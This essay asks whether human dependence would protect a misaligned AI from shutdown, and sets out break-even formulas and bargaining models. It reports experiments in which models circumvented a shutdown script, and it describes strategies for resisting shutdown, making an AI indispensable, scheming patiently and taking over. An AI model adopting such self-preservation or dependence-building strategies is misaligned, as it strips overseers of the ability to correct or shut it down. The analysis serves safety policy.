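# Whether human dependence on AI would protect a misaligned AI from being shut down

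## Why an AI might fear retaliation, and when dependence would prevent it

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would reject. People who discovered one could retaliate by switching it off, cutting the power to its data centres, or building a rival AI to replace or oppose it. An AI that wanted power against human wishes would have to plan for retaliation, and it would have roughly two options. One is a first strike, an attack that removes people's ability to retaliate before they use it. The other is indispensability, which means becoming so necessary to economies and armed forces that people who could still retaliate choose not to, because they expect that removing the AI would do them more harm than good. The essay *Takeover Not Required* argues that people will make AI indispensable themselves, by handing over control and then being unable to take it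 back.

### Why being switched off would matter

The usual argument is that staying on is useful for almost any goal an AI might have, such as running a company at a profit, because it can rarely achieve that goal once it is off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) rely on this argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* when they call it a fallacy that people could simply switch off a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Such a system could spread copies of itself through the internet, hack into critical systems to gain bargaining leverage, or persuade people to leave it on. They argue that the only chance to stop it is before it becomes that capable.

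A first strike becomes tempting in this earlier period. People fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, and the AI has grounds to expect that they will shut it down before it does. Both sides may then do better by moving first, even if both would rather cooperate, a pattern that scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. But a first strike by the AI could fail, and a failed strike would remove any doubt that the AI was dangerous. If the AI could count on people not to shut it down because they depended on it, it would have much less reason to take that risk.

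Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the standard arguments that an AI would resist shutdown prove less than their users suppose. An AI may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for what people want, can conflict with its own survival. Even if staying on serves one goal, it may not serve the AI's goals as a whole.

The test evidence is also weaker than it first appears. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.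 Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. Thorstad adds that the task involved no significant harm.

These are older models, and a maths quiz is weak evidence of how a system that plans around human opposition would behave. So the argument that dependence would protect an AI applies only if the AI has goals that outlast its current task, can foresee how people will react, and is not yet strong enough to ignore them.

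### Six properties that make a system hard to unplug

Officials at the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office once asked the researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. Sourbut's answer became the essay *Can't we just unplug it?*, which names six properties that make a system, from a bank to a virus, difficult to turn off. The essay sets aside whether an AI would want to stay on.

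The first is *rapidity*. The system gains power faster than people can react, as a flash flood does. An AI could do this if it were good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement. *Imperceptibility* also prevents a timely response, because people fail to notice the growing power or the harmful aim until too late. Coups that rely on treachery work this way. Harmful aims are hard to detect in AI because researchers have no dependable way to read a trained network's goals from its internal workings, and watching its behaviour cannot by itself provide a general guarantee about those goals.

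*Robustness* makes a system laborious to unplug. Engineers build online services without any single point of failure so that they survive a power cut, and anyone who wants to shut one down has to find and disable every part. *Expansionism* covers copying, spreading and growth. Invasive species and computer viruses have it. Sourbut gives it special mention because it tends to bring the other properties with it. Spread is often invisible at first, then very fast, and it leaves many copies to find. *Defence* is the capacity to hurt or obstruct whoever tries to unplug the system, through weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection.

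*Dependence* differs from the other protections. The off switch works, and the people who control it may even know that the system is dangerous, but they don't use it because they would lose too much. Defence can also influence people's choices by deterring them, but that requires weapons and a believable threat, whereas dependence requires only that the AI do useful work that would stop if it were shut down. Dependence also needs no secrecy, and people can come to depend on a system while it behaves perfectly well.

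Any one of the six is enough if there is enough of it. They also combine, which matters for the arithmetic further on.

### Why people would leave the switch alone

Systems that people depend on heavily are often called "too big to fail", which Sourbut takes to mean too big for anyone to let them fail without heavy collateral damage. Examples include large banks, energy production, telecoms and supply chains. Such systems are hard to unplug for two reasons. First, other valuable things would be lost with them, which makes unplugging them a worse option. Second, and perhaps more important, those things are somebody's livelihood or comfort, and that person has an incentive to fight the shutdown.

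A single ruler who cared about everyone's interests would have to weigh the first of these reasons but could ignore the second. In an actual society, the second can block a shutdown that would leave people better off overall, because those who would lose by it are organised and certain of their loss, while the disaster is only a possibility. The answer to "can't we just unplug it?" therefore depends on who "we" are. Sourbut points to climate change and energy production, where agreement is hard even though the danger is comparatively clear.

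In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) compare the likely resistance to shutting down an AI to the resistance that protects Bitcoin and illegal websites, which survive because many people are invested in them. They expect some AIs to have devoted users, even fans, who would work against any restriction. Sourbut guesses that early pressure against unplugging will come as much from emotional attachment and concern for the AI's welfare as from economic need, and therefore warns against letting people see AI systems as friends or partners.

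This dependence could develop without anyone planning it, because developers who compete for customers already want products that customers find hard to give up. In a comment under the essay, one reader imagines people coming to depend, economically and emotionally, on limited AI systems, until unplugging them is unthinkable even if everyone agreed there was a 1% chance of those systems being used to exterminate humanity. In this scenario, a more general AI then emerges inside that infrastructure and is protected by the same dependence.

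The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". It distinguishes active loss, where systems undermine their overseers, from passive loss, where people come to rely on AI too much. A misaligned AI protected by dependence is hard to classify because it would involve both, with people's reliance protecting the system while it undermined its overseers. The overseers might keep their legal authority over it throughout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an organisation that keeps formal authority over a system and physical access to it, but finds it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

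### What people depend on, and for how long they can do without it

It matters a lot whether people depend on one model or on AI as a whole. If a hospital schedules its operations with one company's model and a competitor sells one nearly as good, removing the first model means the hospital has to go through the trouble of switching. Its dependence protects that model only until the substitute is ready. If the hospital depends on AI as a whole, the only substitutes are people and older machinery, and both become less capable when idle. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to lose the skills and knowledge for work they have handed over, at which point shutting the AIs down might become impossible as well as disruptive.

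*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) holds that once an AI is built into power grids, communications and the financial system, shutting it down may disrupt civilisation. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes an extreme case in which AI has fully automated the economy, replacing human-made machines with robotic factories and specialised computers that people can neither run nor repair. The AI then stops working, perhaps because it has altered itself to collect unlimited reward for doing nothing useful. People have to rebuild without it, possibly from a primitive level and amid violent conflict. Whether this threatens human survival depends on the state of the world at the time. Neither paper estimates the size of the loss.

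The length of an interruption matters as much. People get through a short one by using stocks, working overtime and postponing work, and they later make up much of what they lost. They couldn't catch up this way if the AI were removed permanently. The damage also need not grow in proportion to the length of the interruption. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework for responding to AI systems that have escaped control, warns that even a few days without digital infrastructure could cause severe supply shocks.

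A brief shutdown of a misaligned AI achieves little by itself. Gruetzemacher points out that lifting the restrictions before anyone has removed the threat brings back the original danger. People would have to do without the system until a trustworthy replacement works, and how long that takes depends on why they distrust the system. They can switch to another model if the fault is peculiar to one, but if it comes from training methods that every developer uses, the alternatives are suspect too, and the dependence is on AI as a whole. Sienicki and Sienicki note more generally that fallback capacity helps only if it is sufficiently independent of the failure it is meant to cover.

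### When switching off pays

A simple rule brings these considerations together. Suppose people must decide now whether to switch an AI off. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if it runs on, *L* the loss in that disaster, and *q* the chance that switching off works and so prevents it. Let *C* be the shutdown cost: everything people lose by switching off, including the losses until a replacement works. They pay *C* whether or not the attempt succeeds. Switching off pays if

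*q* × *p* × *L* > *C*.

The left side is the expected loss avoided. Solving for *p* gives the break-even probability, the chance of disaster above which switching off is worth its cost:

*p*\* = *C* / (*q* × *L*).

Nobody has measured these quantities, so any figures only illustrate how the rule behaves. In this example, the disaster costs twenty years of world output and switching off works four times in five, so *q* = 0.8. If the shutdown costs a fifth of a year's output, a very deep recession by any historical standard, then *p*\* = 0.2 / (0.8 × 20) = 1.25%. If food and medical supplies fail and the cost rises to ten years of output, then *p*\* = 10 / (0.8 × 20) = 62.5%.

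| Shutdown cost *C* | Break-even probability, *L* = 2,000 | Break-even probability, *L* = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a substitute is ready) | 0.06% | 0.006% |
| 20 (ordinary economic loss) | 1.25% | 0.125% |
| 200 (two years' output) | 12.5% | 1.25% |
| 1,000 (food and medical supply fail) | 62.5% | 6.25% |

Ordinary economic loss, even if enormous, deters people from shutting down an AI only if they think disaster is very unlikely. Someone who has caught an AI deceiving its operators about its aims will probably put the chance of disaster well above one in eighty. Dependence can protect an AI that people seriously suspect only if shutting it down would threaten things they cannot do without. An AI that is merely very profitable still has to keep suspicion close to zero, so for its safety it relies as much on its misalignment going unnoticed as on human dependence.

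The same calculation applies to the 1% chance of extinction in the reader's comment. With *L* = 2,000 and *C* = 20, that chance is just below break-even, and people would rationally leave the AI running. But this *L* values the human species at only twenty years of world output, which is low. With *L* = 20,000, a 1% chance justifies any shutdown that costs less than 160, or about a year and a half of world output. So if people refused to shut the AI down at 1%, either they would have to be extremely dependent on it or the people deciding would not be counting the whole loss.

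The most similar published proposal to this rule is Gruetzemacher's framework, which sorts responses into classes by the damage they do. The mildest affect at most a single data centre. The most severe shut down critical infrastructure such as the power supply, disrupting medical care, food and water for perhaps billions of people. The framework proposes using each class once the damage from an incident roughly reaches the damage that the response itself would cause. The logic is similar to this rule's, but the framework leaves out *q* and compares the cost of responding with the damage from the incident rather than with a probability of worse to come. It also shows that part of *C* may have nothing to do with reliance on AI. For example, if the only way to stop an AI is to cut the electricity, the harm comes from people's dependence on electricity.

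The break-even probability also depends on *q*, the chance that a shutdown succeeds. If the AI has spread copies of itself and *q* falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the break-even probability when *C* is 20 rises from 1.25% to 5%. People can also wait for better evidence, which may be sensible when *p* is near the threshold. But a shutdown becomes harder to justify if dependence deepens and copies multiply in the meantime. If *C* grows to 100 while *q* falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold rises to 12.5%, ten times the original 1.25%, and evidence that would once have justified a shutdown may no longer be enough. Waiting can also favour people, who may use the time to build a rival AI, and bargaining models address whether any arrangement based on dependence could survive that.

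### Who decides, and what they stand to lose

So far the rule has treated humanity as one decision-maker that pays the whole cost and receives the whole benefit. No such body holds the switch. A company or a government does, and it will weigh its own share of each. If it bears a fraction *a* of the shutdown cost and a fraction *b* of the loss in a disaster, its break-even probability becomes

*p*\* = (*a* / *b*) × *C* / (*q* × *L*).

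A country whose economy depends on the AI more than most might bear half of a shutdown cost of 20 and 5% of the disaster. The ratio *a*/*b* is then 10, so the country would shut the AI down only if the probability of disaster exceeded 12.5%, compared with 1.25% for the world as a whole. For the firm that sells the AI, shutdown would wipe out its business, say 2.5% of the total cost, while its owners and staff would bear perhaps 0.01% of a worldwide disaster. The ratio is 250 and the threshold is above 300%, so a firm that considered only its own finances would never shut the AI down, however sure it was of disaster. This figure exaggerates, because real firms also answer to courts and governments, and their staff have families. But ordinary economic loss can still protect an AI if whoever controls the shutdown would bear a much larger share of its cost than of the disaster.

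If one country shuts down its own copies of an AI while others keep theirs running, it takes its share of the losses but barely reduces the danger, so *q* is low here too. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a shared international off-switch, whose members would include the United States, Britain and China, so that AI systems could be shut down everywhere at once. That would raise *q*, and no country would have to fear falling behind the others. They also advise against deploying AI where shutting it down would cause extreme losses, especially in critical infrastructure, which would keep *C* small.

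Gruetzemacher would lower *C* after the fact by preparing food, medical and power supplies for an emergency shutdown. Leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the harm is survivable. If such preparations cut *C* from 1,000 to 200, the world's break-even probability falls from 62.5% to 12.5%. An AI that could foresee this would have less reason to believe it was indispensable, and the threat of shutdown would deter it again.

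Conversely, a country that hardly uses the AI might bear 1% of the losses from a shutdown but 5% of the losses from the disaster. Its threshold would then be 0.25%, far below everyone else's, so it would want the AI shut down long before the AI's users did. But it can't switch the AI off directly, and outside measures such as sabotage or an attack on data centres are less likely to work and could start a war.

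## The argument that people will hand over control and be unable to take it back

The idea that people might need their machines too much to switch them off is older than computers. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a fictional scholar warns that machines turn from servants into masters by steps too small to notice. If people lost every machine at once, along with all mechanical knowledge and all machine-made food, the scholar writes, "we should become extinct in six weeks". He concludes that people should immediately destroy every machine they can spare, because rebelling will do more harm the longer they wait. *Darwin Turing Dawkins* (2024) similarly claims that if someone turned off all computers, most readers would probably be dead within a month, and their neighbours would be unable to help.

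Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people and injured 23, gave the argument its best-known form in a 1995 manifesto. He expected people to drift into dependence on machines because machines made better decisions, until running society became too complex for human minds. Turning the machines off would then "amount to suicide". He did not expect people to surrender power deliberately or machines to seize it. Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in this passage. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes it as a warning about a side effect of successfully building an AI that shares human values. So the argument doesn't require a misaligned AI, although a misaligned AI would benefit if the argument were true.

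These early versions don't explain why people who saw the danger coming would fail to stop it. *Takeover Not Required* tries to explain this. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the world to agree to stop developing AI before it becomes too powerful to control, in a series whose contributors speak only for themselves. The essay predicts that people will hand over control willingly, even enthusiastically. It relies on four premises: the most capable system will be the most widely used, firms that check its decisions will lose to firms that don't, people will get used to each improvement, and a shutdown would need agreement that existing institutions cannot reach.

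### The most capable system will already be in use

Organisations generally give work to the best AI they can find or afford. A system powerful enough to threaten everyone would probably also be the best at most kinds of work, so by then it would already be running much of the economy and would not need to break in. According to the essay, safety researchers once debated how strictly developers would isolate their most advanced systems. Developers instead let their models run code with little supervision, and customers rushed to connect them to their own tools and databases, because it was profitable.

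However, a new system is in its developer's laboratory before any customer uses it. If it becomes dangerous there, the developer can shut it down with little disruption to anyone else, because no hospital or power company depends on it yet. Dependence can protect an AI only if the AI becomes dangerous after its release or hides the danger until then.

The essay also notes that customers readily switch to a better model, and that AI makes switching easier because it can rebuild software and convert old data. This is a problem for the argument, because a model that wins customers by being the best can lose them when a better one arrives. Customers can't give up the work the model does, but another model could do it. The premise therefore supports dependence on AI as a whole much better than dependence on one model. The essay responds that every major developer is trying to build a single system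 that outperforms all others at everything. If one succeeded and stayed well ahead, there would be no adequate substitute for its model. But the essay concedes that the market could remain divided among different systems.

### Firms that check decisions will lose to firms that don't

In the essay's example, two investment firms use equally powerful AIs to trade shares. At one firm, a team studies each recommendation before acting on it, asking the AI to explain itself and running tests and simulations where the explanation is unclear. The other firm follows the recommendations without checking them. If the AI is reliably better than human traders, the second firm makes much more money because it can complete hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

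Checking an AI's plans may eventually become impossible, not just slow. People might be unable to follow a superintelligence's plan for curing cancer, just as a dog with an upset stomach could not follow the reasoning that leads from a fungus in the Amazon to an antibiotic.

The example assumes that the AI's advice is reliable. When software is wrong, acting quickly without checks can be ruinous. In August 2012, a fault in the trading software of Knight Capital, an American firm, sent out many unintended orders, and the firm lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. People can also test a plan without understanding the reasoning behind it, as regulators do when they approve a drug based on clinical trials. If the law requires every firm to run such tests, no firm gains an advantage by skipping them.

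These replies are weaker if a misaligned AI behaves properly until it acts on its hidden aim. Before then, it would earn the second firm as much as a trustworthy AI would, and because competition rewards profits, any money the first firm spent on investigating the AI's aims would look wasted. So the premise is most convincing when checking the AI's aims matters most.

### Each improvement will become the new normal

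In 2016 Google used AI from its subsidiary DeepMind to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. The MIRI essay argues that people soon stop regarding such a gain as a bonus and start planning around it. Its example is a hospital that adopts AI and goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200. If the hospital later proposed to remove the AI, people would see this as a decision to let 100 people die every week, even though they had recently found the earlier standard acceptable.

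This figure may be too low, because it assumes the staff can still work as well as they did before. Suppose the hospital has cut posts and its doctors are out of practice, so that without AI they would save only 40 people a week. Removing the AI would then lead to 160 more deaths a week, or 8,320 in total if a trustworthy replacement took a year to arrive.

The essay overstates the premise when it says that going backwards is never acceptable. In March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, aviation authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, one of the newest airliners in service. The American regulator kept it grounded for 20 months. Airlines lost a great deal of money, but they had other aircraft, so most people could still fly. By contrast, the United States closed its airspace to civilian flights after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and began to reopen it about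 two days later. People can give up one product for a long time if they have substitutes, but giving up a whole technology is much harder. This premise too, therefore, mainly concerns dependence on AI as a whole.

### A shutdown would need agreement that institutions cannot reach

Suppose a small group of researchers discovered a threat to human survival that people could end by turning off the internet for three days. According to the essay, people probably wouldn't do it. No authority has the trust of both left and right, and no group of experts could persuade the leaders of America, Europe, Russia and China alike. Opponents would call the threat exaggerated or an excuse to take away people's freedom. They could stop the shutdown without winning the argument, because it would need everyone to act at once and would fail if enough people refused.

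The essay cites the American response to Thomas Edison's death in 1931 as a historical parallel. According to the essay, the government briefly considered cutting off electricity across the country for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. This is weak evidence of how people would act in an emergency, because a blackout in Edison's honour would have protected nobody, so even a small risk to life was a good reason to reject it. The story is better evidence of how quickly dependence can grow, since Edison had opened his first commercial power station in New York less than fifty years earlier.

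The essay also cites two real blackouts, attributing as many as 90 deaths to the one in New York in 2003 and some 700 to the one in Texas in 2021. The Texas outages lasted only days, not over two weeks as the essay claims. If the death toll is about right, the shorter duration strengthens the point that even a brief interruption can kill many people.

But a shutdown doesn't always need general agreement. Countries grounded the 737 MAX separately over about three days, starting with China. Most of Europe followed, and the United States, where Boeing is based, was among the last. Each government could act alone because it controlled its own airspace. Similarly, a company that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it without anyone else's consent. Wider agreement is needed when copies run in many countries, or when people distrust AI in general rather than one model.

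The aviation authorities also had two crashes as evidence. The essay argues that the evidence about AI will be much less clear. While systems are weak, people can reasonably say it is too soon for a shutdown. When systems might be strong enough to be dangerous, experts will still disagree, and some will argue that one more step is safe. That seems plausible, although an AI that made an obvious but limited attempt to escape control could change opinion quickly. The essay also calls for work to begin now on the international arrangements a shutdown would need. Its premise therefore describes current institutions and would no longer hold if they improved.

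### Why armed forces would find it harder to withdraw

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also argues that dependence on AI leads to more dependence. AI systems begin with emails and administrative tasks, then manage projects, departments and finally supply chains too large for any person to oversee. Once AI sets the pace of business, companies need more AI to keep up. The same happens in the armed forces. A country that removed AI from its military would also be weaker than countries that kept it, so its government would have to keep relying on automated defence.

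Keeping up old skills helps an army less than it helps a hospital. A hospital whose staff have kept their skills can save as many people without AI as it did before, but an army that is as good as it was before AI could still lose, because its enemies have improved. Most of this disadvantage comes from withdrawing alone, so a treaty under which every country removed AI from its forces at the same time could in principle avoid it.

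Governments would need a way to check that others were complying. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, include the gradual loss of human power among the dangers that arms control should address, but they think arms control is not ready for it. Under a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors could measure the neutrons a missile gave off to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked identical on the outside. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable test that would detect a dangerous AI before it did harm. It would probably also be hard to confirm that a rival had removed AI from its command systems, because software is easy to copy and hide.

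A country's dependence on military AI would not deter its enemies from attacking that AI. They might even have a stronger motive to disable it, because doing so would cripple the forces that relied on it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states already have the motive and the means to sabotage a rival's AI project if it seems close to dominating others or escaping control.

They nevertheless recommend that countries adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrate AI into military command, because they consider this increasingly essential to military strength. They also want people to keep meaningful control. Their position is consistent, but it shows that the pressure to adopt military AI is so strong that a government can understand exactly how dependence develops and still conclude that it must go ahead.

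### What happens when economies and states no longer need people

So far the obstacle to a shutdown has been the harm it would do to people who could still carry it out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people might accept that harm but could no longer make anyone shut the AI down.

The argument starts with why economies and governments serve ordinary people. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But both also depend on people. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which has given them reasons to provide education and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse an order.

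AI could remove this need in stages. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. AI may be able to compete in nearly all mental work, including the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. Firms that insisted on human staff and close supervision would fall behind. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, so some skills would start to disappear before AI could replace them.

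As people earned less, they would spend less, and firms would have less reason to produce what people need. In the milder outcome, people would live comfortably on investments or state payments but have little influence over the economy. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people could not afford necessities.

Governments would change for similar reasons. A state that could live on taxes from AI profits would have much less financial reason to care whether its citizens were educated and productive. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live mainly on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Automated security forces would also be less likely to refuse orders, and AI surveillance might allow a government to stop protests before they grew. People would then lose revolution as a last resort. Redistribution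 could support them, but they would be relying on a state that no longer needed their work or cooperation.

No AI has to plan this transfer of control, and each system might do exactly what its users ask. The transfer can continue just because companies resist regulation to protect future profits, states compete for economic and military advantages, and some people defend their relationships with AI companions.

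Suppose most citizens came to fear an AI that managed their country's taxes and police. Today they could strike, withhold taxes, or hope that police officers would refuse to use force against them. They would lose most of this power if the state needed neither their work nor their money and machines did the policing, and this is partly why the AI would be hard to remove. But the officials or owners who controlled the AI might still be able to replace it with another model, and they wouldn't need public support to do so.

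The evidence from oil-rich states is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can survive after a government becomes less dependent on ordinary taxes. In Iran, strikes by oil workers in late 1978 cut off much of the Shah's income and helped bring down the monarchy. His government could manage without most citizens' taxes, but it still needed the oil workers. The argument therefore requires AI to replace such groups as well as the general workforce.

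Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. Most do little paid work and none serve as soldiers, yet democratic governments compete for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to become less meaningful as politicians rely on AI to decide which laws to propose, draft them, and explain existing laws. That could happen, but it does not follow from the loss of economic power alone.

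Some of the argument can be tested with data. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and other capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. If labour's share stayed near 60% while AI became much more capable and common, that would count against their prediction.

### A patient AI that encourages dependence

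An AI might also encourage dependence deliberately. Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, imagines an AI that does not age and can wait. It earns people's trust and becomes part of their communications, energy, finance, health care and supply chains. Over decades it influences policy and how resources are allocated, until people depend on it so heavily that they can barely resist. It waits until then to take control openly.

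From the outside, the early decades could look like the unplanned process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Customers would adopt AI because it was useful, and their growing dependence would reveal nothing about the AI's aims. But a scheming AI could also make itself harder to remove. For example, it might truthfully tell a hospital that shutting down its backup systems and cutting staff training would save money.

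For the plan to work, the AI would have to keep its aim secret for decades and either survive every upgrade or ensure that later models shared the aim. Customers who routinely switch to the best model would threaten the plan even if they suspected nothing. The unplanned process doesn't have this weakness, because dependence can keep growing while people replace one model after another.

Yampolskiy also gives dependence a different purpose from the one in the MIRI essay. In his account, the patient AI uses it to prepare for a takeover once people can no longer respond effectively. Dependence there only delays the first strike and makes it safer for the AI.

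### Keeping a way back

Sienicki and Sienicki think dependence doesn't have to weaken people's control over an AI. Independent fallback systems, people who retain their expertise, and tested procedures for switching over can make an interruption less damaging, though they don't guarantee that withdrawal will always be possible.

In reply, they challenge the premise that each improvement becomes something people cannot give up, but they don't dispute that the best system will be widely used or that firms will be under pressure to stop checking it. If they are right, agreement on a shutdown may be easier to reach, because a less disruptive shutdown should provoke less opposition.

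Such preparation could save thousands of lives at the hospital. Without it, removing the AI causes 160 deaths a week for a year, or 8,320 in total. If the staff keep their old skills, there are 100 deaths a week, or 5,200 over the year. If the staff are out of practice but a tested replacement is ready in four weeks, there are 640 deaths in total. With both, there are 400. In this example, having a replacement ready sooner saves far more lives than keeping up old skills, although those skills would matter most if people distrusted every available AI.

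Preparation cannot prevent every death while the hospital waits, because its old methods save only 100 people a week even if they work perfectly. So the reply works better against Kaczynski's claim than against the MIRI essay's. Good preparation could stop a shutdown from amounting to suicide, but some people would still die, and their deaths would give opponents of the shutdown a strong argument. Still, the harm from a shutdown would have to be nearly ruinous to protect an AI that people seriously suspect, and preparation could keep it below that level.

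The harder problem is getting organisations to prepare. Backup staff and regular drills cost money, and a firm that does without them can charge less. The same competitive pressure discourages firms from checking an AI's decisions. Governments could counter it by requiring essential services to practise working without AI, just as building and safety rules can require hospitals to keep emergency generators. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that one kind of backup, running more copies of the same hazardous system, can make that system harder to stop.

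Preparing to work without AI would help armed forces less than civilian services, because soldiers who could fight well without AI might still face an enemy that used it. If a country kept enough engineers, doctors and officials able to work without AI, a shutdown would be less disruptive. Those workers would also have some power to demand one, because their refusal to work could still disrupt the state.

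## Whether a deal based on dependence could last, given that people can build rivals

Old skills and backup machinery can get people through the weeks after a shutdown, but the substitute most likely to take over all of an AI's work is another AI, which people can build because they built the first. An AI that relies on human dependence for its safety therefore relies on an unwritten deal, in which people leave it running and benefit from its work, and it keeps working and does not attack them. Each side will keep to the deal only while it expects to do better that way than by fighting, and every new rival AI changes those expectations.

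### Fighting wastes resources, so a deal should exist

Political scientists study such deals with the bargaining model of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) treats war as a puzzle because it destroys things that both sides want, so both would gain by agreeing beforehand on the division they expect it to produce. In his example, two sides have $100 to divide. Either can go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Because of the $20 cost, war is worth only 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30.

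To apply this to AI, let a fight mean either a first strike by the AI or an attempt by people to shut it down for good. Suppose the world produces 1 unit of output per period, which the two sides share. The AI's share might consist of computing power and electricity that it can use for its own purposes. Both sides value the next period's output at 90% of this period's, so all output from now on is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Whoever wins a fight gets everything from then on. If the AI would win 30% of the time, and a fight would cost it 0.1 and people 0.05, then fighting is worth

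0.3 × 10 − 0.1 = 2.9 to the AI, and

0.7 × 10 − 0.05 = 6.95 to people.

People would give up to 10 − 6.95 = 3.05 to avoid the fight, and the AI would accept anything above 2.9. Both would be satisfied if the AI got 30% of output in every period, which is worth 3. Like the figures in the break-even table, these are invented to show how the model works.

The model represents dependence as a loss that people would suffer in a fight. If they stood to lose a whole period's output along with the AI, they would give up as much as 4 to avoid a fight, or 40% of output in every period. Peace would be easier to arrange, but the AI could also demand more in return.

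Even under a stable deal, people would have to keep spending resources to guard against the AI. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that a state may fight because deterring an enemy forever would take more resources than getting rid of it. If guarding against the AI took 5% of output in every period, people would lose 0.5 in total. In the example without dependence, any deal the AI would accept would then leave them at most 10 − 2.9 − 0.5 = 6.6, which is less than the 6.95 they would get by fighting.

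### How the two sides could misjudge each other

Fearon's deal is impossible if both sides are sure they will win. Each then values war at $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to hide or exaggerate its strength. In 1904 Russia's leaders expected to beat Japan easily, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but it couldn't convince the Russians without giving away how it planned to fight. An AI would have the same difficulty, because to prove its strength it might have to reveal which security flaws it would exploit, and people could then fix them.

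In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects such misjudgements to be more common between people and AIs than between states. AI test scores don't show how likely an AI is to win a conflict, and nobody has fought such a war before. People may also assume that machines will always obey, and so not recognise AIs as parties they could bargain with.

Dependence makes misjudgement even more likely, because nobody knows the full damage a shutdown would do until it happens. An AI could overestimate how badly people need it and demand too much, or people could claim to have a substitute ready when they don't.

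But more information doesn't always bring peace. In Powell's example, Britain became more certain about Hitler's aims in 1939 and concluded that he wanted more than it would ever concede. People who learned exactly what a misaligned AI wanted might reach the same conclusion.

The model also treats each side as a single decision-maker. One reader of the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected to this, and another compared AI disaster to an earthquake or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. Goldstein answers that one AI, or several acting together, would only need enough power to compete with states. The asteroid comparison fits an AI strong enough to ignore people, a case Goldstein leaves out because people would have nothing to bargain with.

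### Why an AI might choose trade, and what people would get

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI, draws an optimistic conclusion from this kind of model. He accepts that misaligned AIs will probably exist and will hide their aims while they are weak. But he expects them to keep compromising, trading and obeying laws once they are strong, partly because other AIs of similar power would obstruct a takeover. Wealth, business revenue and national power are very unequally distributed, yet a single party rarely holds more than 80% of any of them. Barnett also thinks that an AI able to take over would usually do better not to, because war is wasteful and might fail, while trading within the law could make the AI very rich. People's weakness would make them easier to defeat, but it would also give an AI less reason to fight them.

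Barnett once put the chance of a catastrophic takeover within 50 years at perhaps 10%. More recently, he estimated a 5% chance that misaligned AI would directly cause human extinction if AI transforms the economy this century.

One objection is that an AI's ambitions might extend so far beyond Earth that fifty years of rebuilding after a war would matter little compared with what it could gain. The model would represent this as an AI that values the future almost as much as the present. If both sides valued each period at 99% of the one before, all future output would be worth 100 instead of 10, while the loss from a fight would stay the same. A deal would still exist, but the loss it avoided would be a tenth as large relative to what was at stake.

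Trade also requires that the buyer can't get the same thing more cheaply elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* with the example of someone who hopes to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault a single biscuit for $77. Even if the biscuit were worth that much to Arnault, he could buy one for less. Yudkowsky is arguing against the hope that people could pay a superintelligence to spare them, but his argument also applies to an AI that sells its work to people. If rivals can do the same work and anyone can copy them cheaply, competition will push the price down towards the cost of running the computers. People could then depend completely on AI as a whole without any single AI earning much or being safe from replacement.

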